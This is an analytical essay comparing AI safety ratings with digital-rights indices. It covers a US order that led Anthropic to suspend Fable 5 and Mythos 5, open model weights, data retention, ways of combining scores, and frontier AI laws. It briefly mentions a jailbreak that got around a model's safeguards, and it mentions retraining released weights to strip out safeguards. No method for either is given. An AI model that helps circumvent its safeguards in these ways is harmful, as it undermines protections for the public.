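Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

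The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer that day. It argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new releases.

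The order came too late for the FLI Index's July edition, and RDR does not score Anthropic, but their indicators give a fair idea of how each would rate the response.

RDR's closest indicator is F10, which covers network shutdowns but applies only to telecoms companies. It gives credit to companies that explain how they handle shutdown orders, commit to push back, notify users directly, and name the authority behind each order. Anthropic promptly published the order's scope and its own objections, but did not name the department that sent it. Because RDR scores standing policies, a statement about one order would probably earn partial credit at best. To earn more, Anthropic would need to publish a general process and a commitment covering future orders.

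A safety panel could credit Anthropic for the speed of the withdrawal, and for the thousands of hours that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent testing Fable's safeguards before release. It could also mark Anthropic down if it thought the jailbreak was more serious than the company did. None of the FLI indicators scores obedience to a government order as such.

Anthropic then said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Both families could approve of this, safety raters because it would let governments block a release and RDR because it would limit that power. They would have conflicted more sharply if Anthropic had kept the models running while it challenged the order in court. RDR could have treated that as resistance to an overbroad demand, while a safety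 rater who believed the danger was real would have wanted the models shut down first.

The order also brought two of RDR's own aims into conflict. It covered only foreign nationals, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic also cut off many people whom the government had not asked it to exclude. To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality, which usually means asking for identity documents, a practice F11 opposes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need such controls. If more such orders follow, identity checks may spread because of export law rather than any safety rating.

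### Open model weights

Releasing a model's weights both raises and lowers a company's marks within a single domain of the FLI Index. Under "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", the Future of Life Institute treats a full release as a risk because anyone can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. It lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral as having released their leading models without protection against this. Under "User Privacy", the index counts releasing weights in a company's favour because a hospital, for example, can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer.

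Suppose a panellist gave a company an F on the first indicator and an A on the second for the same release. The average would be 2.0, a C, the same as for a company with mediocre marks on both. The published grade covers the whole domain, so a reader couldn't tell the two companies apart.

The case for releasing a model's weights is mixed on rights grounds too. Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't need an account, so the developer can't ban them, read their chats or give those chats to the police. But someone who discovers that a stranger has used a modified model to make sexual images of them can't get an effective remedy from the developer, because it can't switch off the stranger's copy. RDR values both privacy and remedy, and the release strengthens the first but weakens the second. RDR's index scores services and has no indicator on weights, so it does not settle how much each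 should count.

The June order shows why the decision is hard to reverse. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. No developer could have disabled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. That inability protects users from a government that wants to suppress a useful model, but it leaves the public exposed if the model turns out to be dangerous.

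### Necessity, proportionality and notice

Human-rights law offers a way to reconcile many of these conflicts, because it allows some intrusions on privacy and expression. Ranking Digital Rights also accepts actions that interfere with users' privacy if they are "lawful, proportionate, and for a justifiable purpose". Under this approach, a company may use an intrusive measure only if it is needed to address a real risk. The company must also choose the least intrusive version that works and tell people about it. Safety raters have little reason to object, because an unnecessary intrusion does not make anyone safer.

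Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is a good test because the company later redesigned it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives some support to the view that the rule is necessary, because it too concludes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Some stored record therefore seems necessary, at least for the most capable models.

Anthropic may not have had to hold the record itself. In August, OpenAI previewed a system in which customers keep their data on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys they control. Software looks for patterns and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the chats, although the company still keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for human review.

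Anthropic soon announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic. Warnings go to the customer's staff. This suits banks and law firms, where rules may limit who can see a document.

The original rule meets the notice standard because Anthropic announced it and published the retention period. It was defensible as a proportionate temporary measure, but it is hard to justify once a less intrusive design works. Anthropic weakened its case that the rule was necessary by letting some customers use Fable with zero retention before the new system was ready. It still applies its real-time checks to those customers and can withdraw the arrangement, so it may have judged the added risk acceptable for businesses it knew.

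The redesign could reduce safety, because if the customer's own security staff are misusing the model, they may be the first to see the warning. Anthropic calls the system state-of-the-art, but its announcement gives no figures on how much misuse the system catches compared with the old rule. A safety rater would need those figures before treating the two as equivalent.

The system also benefits business customers more than individual subscribers. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 business customers, who could refuse to buy the model, and its discussions included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Individual subscribers already had a retention period before Fable, and they cannot use the new storage option.

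## Whether the two could borrow from each other or be combined

Few indicators on the two kinds of scorecard conflict outright, so publishers could try to use them together. They could merge the two scores into one, publish them side by side, or keep them separate and borrow individual questions from each other.

### A combined score

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have scores from both RDR and SaferAI. To average the two, we can first put both on a scale from 0 to 1:

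rescaled score = (company's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Alphabet's RDR score of 49, for example, becomes (49 − 47) ÷ (50 − 47), or 0.67. The last column gives the combined score when RDR has a weight of w and SaferAI has a weight of 1 − w.

| Company | RDR | Rescaled | SaferAI | Rescaled | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50 | 1 | 18 | 0 | w |
| Alphabet | 49 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
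| Meta | 47 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 1 − w |

Meta leads if RDR's weight is below one third, Alphabet leads between one third and two thirds, and Microsoft leads above two thirds. The scores don't determine which weight a publisher should use. A publisher that thought users' rights twice as important as severe risks would give RDR a weight of two thirds, where Alphabet and Microsoft tie.

The weights in a combined score determine how much a gain on rights offsets a loss on risk. Both sets of scores happen to span three points here, so at equal weights one RDR point offsets one SaferAI point. A platform that stopped asking users to prove their identity would gain about 1.8 points from RDR. That would offset a fall of about seven points in its SaferAI score for risk treatment, one of four equally weighted dimensions, and such a trade-off seems hard to defend.

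Weights matter so much in this example because RDR and SaferAI rank the three companies in opposite orders. If one company led on both lists, it would stay first under any weighting. An example with three companies therefore can't show that every combined ranking would be this sensitive to the weights, or which weight is right. It also leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead SaferAI's ratings but have no RDR score. The weights at which the ranking changes are uncertain too, because the scores are whole numbers and the gaps between them are small. Rounding alone could put the weight at which Meta and Alphabet tie almost anywhere from zero to two thirds.

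Adding a fourth company causes a different problem. RDR gave Amazon 27 and SaferAI gave it 18, so it comes last or joint last on both. But its low RDR score widens the range of RDR scores from 3 points to 23, which raises Meta's rescaled RDR score from 0 to 0.87. Meta then leads until RDR's weight reaches about 0.79, and Microsoft leads only above 0.94. At equal weights, first place passes from Alphabet to Meta, although neither company's original scores have changed.

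A publisher could avoid this by averaging the original percentages, which don't depend on who else is on the list. The cut-offs would then stay at one third and two thirds with or without Amazon. However, this would treat a point from RDR as equal to one from SaferAI, where full marks would require meeting an ideal that no AI company has come near.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would at least make it harder for a strong score to offset a weak one. A company with scores of 90 and 10 has the same ordinary average as a company with 50 on both, but the square root of the product is 30 for the first and 50 for the second. This is a reasonable choice for anyone who thinks that good privacy policies should not make up for poor control of dangerous models. It still needs a common scale, and only five companies have both scores.

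### Two scores side by side

Printing both scores avoids having to decide how much a point on one is worth on the other, and it still allows some firm comparisons. A company that does at least as well as another on both lists, and better on one, can't fall behind it under any weighting. This settles six of the ten pairs among the five companies with both scores, with Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each ahead of both Amazon and X. It doesn't settle the order of the top three, or the order of X and Amazon, since X did better with RDR and Amazon with SaferAI.

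The main danger is that readers will compare the two scores directly. Microsoft's 50 in the 2025 RDR Index was the highest of any company, and the median was 38.5. Its 18 from SaferAI was the median, and the highest score was 34. Microsoft does look relatively stronger on rights, but by much less than readers would conclude from the raw scores. Printing the best score and the median beside each result would prevent most of this confusion. The display should also give the date of the evidence and mark missing scores as "not assessed", so that nobody reads Anthropic's lack of an RDR score as a pass or a fail.

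Even two headline scores may be too few. In the thematic scores that Ranking Digital Rights publishes with its index, Apple comes second of 14 on government demands, with 72 per cent, and last on enforcement of its own rules, with 12 per cent. Meta has 68 per cent on government demands but 13 per cent on requests from private parties. Someone worried about police access to their data would learn more from the score on government demands than from either company's total. The publishers could show such results under the two headline scores without agreeing on anything.

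### Questions that each could borrow

Borrowing requires more cooperation than a shared display, but publishers can borrow one question at a time. The six questions below are examples, and no publisher has adopted them in this form.

| Who would ask | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety raters | What share of its bans for dangerous misuse does the company estimate were mistakes? | A second review of randomly chosen misuse bans, including bans that nobody appealed |
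| Safety raters | How many users appealed against such bans, and how many succeeded? | Counts for each rule, with the number of appeals still undecided |
| Safety raters | Which governments told the company to restrict or change a model, and what did it do? | A log giving the authority, legal basis, scope and outcome of each demand |
| Digital-rights indices | What measured result would make the company change how it enforces a rule? | A published threshold, the action tied to it, and regular measurements |
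| Digital-rights indices | Did outsiders test a new moderation or recommendation system for harm to users' rights before release? | The testers' names, funding and access, the dates, the findings, and the company's response |
| Digital-rights indices | Does the company promise to act, or only say that it may? | The wording of the policy |

#### What safety raters could ask

Safety raters have their own reasons to ask about mistaken bans, since false alarms take up reviewers' time and can lock out the security researchers who find flaws in models. But a company could avoid mistaken bans by banning nobody, so a rater would also need to know how much misuse the company misses. The company could estimate this by having testers attempt planned attacks and counting how many it misses.

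The sample should contain only bans for dangerous misuse. If these made up 1 per cent of a company's bans, a random sample of 1,000 from all its bans would contain only about ten of them, far too few to estimate an error rate. The company would have to record the reason for each ban so that it could sample the misuse cases separately. Appeal counts are easier to produce, but a high success rate on appeal is ambiguous, so a rater could give credit for publishing the counts and use the sample to judge accuracy.

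The question about governments should cover demands to loosen a safeguard as well as demands to withdraw a model. It would then include both the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models and the June order to suspend Fable 5. If the law bars a company from disclosing a demand, the rater could accept a statement that the company is not free to answer.

#### What digital-rights indices could ask

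SaferAI's checklist offers a model for measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues look for a "key risk indicator", which measures how large a risk has become, paired with a "key control indicator", which measures how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a stated level. A platform could apply the same idea to automatic removals, for example by promising that if more than 2 per cent of a random sample of removals under a rule turn out to be wrong, people will check every removal under that rule until the error rate falls below 1 per cent.

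RDR's method can give full marks for a clear explanation of a bad practice. Giving credit for a threshold and regular measurements would address this weakness, because a company would have to show how well its enforcement works to earn that credit. The company could still choose a lax threshold, so the scorer should publish the threshold as well as the points.

Readers would learn little from a yes-or-no answer about outside testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies in its survey about each outside tester's financial and governance ties to the company and commercial dependence on it. A digital-rights index could copy those questions almost word for word.

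It should also cover what happened after the evaluation. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports on frontier AI published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. This doesn't show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the warnings, because they may have fixed some of the problems without saying so. But a rater who gives credit for the test alone would not learn whether it led to any changes.

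Penalising discretionary wording is the easiest change, because RDR's researchers already read the policies. "We may notify users where appropriate" could earn 50 points, and "we will notify users within seven days unless the law forbids it" could earn 100. The scorer would have to distinguish an open-ended "may" from a stated exception, because a company that states an exception for when someone's life is in danger has told users something useful and should not lose points for it.

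#### What borrowing would do to the scores

New questions can change a ranking. When RDR revised its index in 2020, Microsoft's score fell from 62 to 50 and Alphabet's from 61 to 48, while the Russian company VK's rose from 21 to 27. X's score fell by only two points, and it moved from fourth place to first among the companies still in the index. A reader who looked only at the ranks would have thought that X had improved. Some policies may also have changed, so the new questions may not explain all of the changes in score.

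Shared questions would also make the two kinds of scorecard agree more, because part of each score would come from the same answers. Anyone who took that agreement as evidence that the scorecards measure the same quality would be misled. Publishers could avoid both problems by reporting the borrowed questions as a separate score for the first few editions.

### Whether indices change companies

This effort is worth more if companies respond to being scored. The clearest evidence that they do comes from the second edition of the FMTI, in May 2024. The first edition had scored ten developers from public documents alone, and they averaged 37 out of 100. For the second, 14 developers submitted reports on the same 100 indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.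 The average score rose to 58.

The index probably caused most of those disclosures, since the developers made them in reports written for it. But a company can disclose more without changing how it behaves. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies gained points on data labour by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. The clarification was useful, but it did not require the companies to treat anyone better.

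Some of the openness did not last either. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. The five companies in the 2025 FMTI that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, an index can get the worst performers to improve without giving the others much reason to disclose more.

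Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has a longer and less encouraging record. Between 2020 and 2025, Microsoft's score stayed at 50, Alphabet's rose from 48 to 49, Apple's from 43 to 44 and Meta's from 45 to 47. Amazon gained more, rising from 20 to 27. No company scored above 50 per cent in 2025, and RDR described the companies as stagnating on their main human-rights commitments.

These figures don't rule out an effect from RDR, because nobody knows what the companies would have published without it. X's collapse shows how far a score can fall when an owner loses interest in disclosure, and pressure from RDR may have kept others from following. Other groups can also use the index to press companies. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2025) used the latest results to criticise the companies' lack of progress, and RDR itself credits investors, along with regulators, for the improvement in China.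 RDR's own contribution is therefore hard to isolate.

Companies may also write their documents to suit the scorer. A company could raise its SaferAI score by turning the published suggestions for improvement into paragraphs of its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. One way to detect this would be to see what companies do after a publisher drops a question. The FMTI stopped asking about appeals in 2025. If developers that used to explain their appeals processes now stop doing so, they were probably writing for the index.

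A promise made to please a scorer can still be worth having if somebody can enforce it. That depends increasingly on the law.

### Frontier AI laws as a source of evidence

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large AI developers four main duties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models.

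| Law or code | Evidence it produces | Does it cover users' rights? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public frameworks and model reports; risk assessments and incident reports for the state | Not directly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Not directly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Not directly |
| EU Code of Practice | Frameworks supplied to the EU's AI Office | Partly |

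The three state laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, so a user whose account is closed by mistake can't sue under them. The EU code is somewhat broader, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But in the EU, figures on bans and complaints are reported under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

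The laws could still help safety raters agree with one another. Credit-rating agencies agree partly because they have standard financial reports to work from, and AI developers have had nothing similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains or company accounts. Standard reports would reduce the disagreement that comes from raters reading different documents, but would do little to bring safety ratings closer to RDR, since the reports contain almost nothing that RDR scores.

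How useful the reports will be depends on choices regulators have yet to make. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists several for California, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Raters may also have to rely on what companies or regulators decide to publish, because California's risk assessments go to a state office and the EU's frameworks go to the AI Office.

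Audits required in Illinois will give raters information that is closer to verified fact. From January 1, 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a duty with no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and must have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

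An audit of this kind would address a problem that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can't solve alone, since both have to take companies at their word. But the auditor would be judging the company against a framework the company wrote itself. An auditor can establish that a company broke a promise to pause, but hardly that it broke a promise to "consider" pausing, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. SB 53 creates the same incentive by fining developers that violate their own frameworks. SaferAI gives higher scores for firm wording, but a cautious legal department may well decide that a few points on a rating are not worth the risk of a million-dollar fine.

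Regulators could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks, one of the choices Singer and colleagues say California still faces. If the minimum included error rates for the systems that detect misuse, auditors in Illinois could check those rates under a similar rule. The rates would then show safety raters whether a safeguard works and RDR how often it wrongly locks people out.
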